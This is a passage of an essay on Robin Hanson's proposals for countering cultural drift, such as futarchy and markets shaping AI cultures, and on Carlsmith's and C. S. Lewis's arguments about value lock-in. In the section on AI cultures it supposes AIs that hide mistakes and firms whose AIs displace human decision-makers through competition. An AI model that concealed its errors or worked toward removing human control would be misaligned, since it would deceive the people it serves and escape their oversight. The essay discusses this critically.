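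Hanson finds that most people who look at futarchy agree it might work but show no interest in trying it. He thinks this is because government is largely a struggle for power, in which the losers submit and pretend the winners were right. If so, the people who would have to introduce futarchy have the most to lose from it.

*Four Culture Fixes* also suggests giving capitalism much more control. Hanson thinks firms still evolve in a healthy way, so he would allow large for-profit governments and let investors pay parents to raise "profitable kids". For example, an investor might give a couple $50,000 towards a third child in return for a share of the child's future earnings. This would probably produce some extra children, but it would favour those likely to earn a lot, who aren't necessarily the ones likely to have good lives or children of their own.

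In *The End of Culture*, Hanson blames most of the cultural drift of recent centuries on capitalism, which changed the parts of life it controlled too fast for the other parts to keep up. He concludes that letting capitalism control every part of life would solve the problem. This follows only if profitable norms also help a society last, and low birth rates in rich capitalist countries are a reason to doubt that they do.

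### Letting capitalism shape AI cultures

People strongly resist giving capitalism more control over human life, but they seem more willing to let it control AIs. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says this makes him a bit more hopeful, provided that roughly human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls.

Twenty firms might each run a large AI workforce, with AIs that report each other's mistakes in some firms and hide them in others. The firms whose AIs hide mistakes would lose customers and close, and the surviving firms would copy the AIs that remain. Competition between workforces would thus improve norms that no single AI could change, and would do so in years rather than centuries.

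Hanson thinks people could block this by loving or hating AIs too much. If they loved AIs, they might protect them from capitalism in many of the ways they protect human workers. If they feared AIs, they might pass laws that force AIs to share human culture. The twenty workforces would then have nearly the same norms, and competition would have few differences to select among. If human culture is drifting into decline, as Hanson believes, the AIs would also have to share its mistakes. He therefore recommends that people regard AIs as neither "sacred nor Satanic".

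A law could instead require AIs to be honest and not to harm people, and leave firms free to vary everything else. That would preserve much of the variety Hanson wants. His argument succeeds against forcing AIs to copy human culture in detail, but not against every attempt to align them.

One reader asked why people should want AI cultures to become more adaptive, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader accused Hanson of confusing different meanings of "adaptive". An AI is adaptive in a market if it makes money for its owner, who then runs more copies of it, but it may not help humans or their culture survive.

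Suppose one firm keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 8% a year, while an equally large rival does without them and grows by 10%. After 50 years the first firm has about 29% of their combined business, and after 200 years it has about 2.5%. Nobody has to dislike people for this to happen. Hanson could reply that humans would still own the firms and could spend the profits as they liked. But people's safety would then depend on their property rights, which the AIs' culture might no longer support. He would also have rescued mainly the culture of AIs from drift.

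### Whether one generation may choose for all later ones

Suppose people could fix the values of everyone who came after them, and were willing to make the sacrifices this required. C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man*, a book from the 1940s, that this would be tyranny. He thought that each gain in human power over nature also gives earlier generations power over later ones. Eventually some generation would learn to decide what all its successors wanted, and a few hundred of its members, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would make the decision. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than any earlier people because the conditioners would have decided how they used those machines.

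Carlsmith discusses Lewis at length and sees a resemblance between his conditioners and the programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition. A fair worldwide vote wouldn't remove the resemblance, because the voters would be few compared with the people born later. If 8 billion people were born every century for a million years, today's 8 billion would equal 0.01% of that total.

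Lewis didn't object to all moral teaching. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. A Roman father who sincerely tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country passes on something he thinks binds them both, as a grown bird teaches a young one to fly. If he says it only because brave sons are useful, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought the conditioners would no longer believe in the Tao and would have only their own impulses to guide them.

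Carlsmith replies that this is a reason to hope that there is an objective morality, not evidence that there is one. And if there isn't one, Lewis's argument goes too far. It implies that every parent is a tyrant, because parents have to teach their children something before the children have settled values of their own to consult.

Carlsmith also rejects the idea that freedom is a fixed quantity, so whatever one generation uses is lost to the next. Suppose you can create either Bob, who loves joy, or Alice, who loves paperclips, and whoever you create will get a machine that can make joy or paperclips. You create Bob because you know he will choose joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes and make paperclips if he wants to. Carlsmith concludes that Bob is as free as anyone else, since everyone's values have causes.

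This is a good reply to Lewis about creating people, but it doesn't justify everything that lock-in might require. One of the warning signs in *AGI and Lock-in* is an AI whose thoughts show doubt about the institution's original principles, and the usual response would be to modify its design. Like retraining a model already in use, that may mean changing an existing mind, not just choosing which mind to create.

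He does think changing an existing mind is sometimes acceptable. If a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind were the only way to stop him from killing five children, you could use it. The justification is that the Nazi is about to commit murder, not that his values differ from yours, so you couldn't use the dart on a peaceful neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden.

Carlsmith also doesn't think that leaving the future to nature is always innocent. Natural selection produced parasitic wasps as well as people, and if one group declines to influence later values, other groups still will. He recommends that humanity become much wiser before making any choice it can't undo.

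His examples suggest a limited lock-in, in which one generation tries to preserve rules against killing and enslavement but leaves later generations free to change almost everything else. Hanson, who prefers law to shared values, might accept this more readily than an attempt to pass on a detailed set of values. But someone would still have to enforce the rules against powerful AIs for thousands of years, and he doesn't trust governments to regulate AIs even now.
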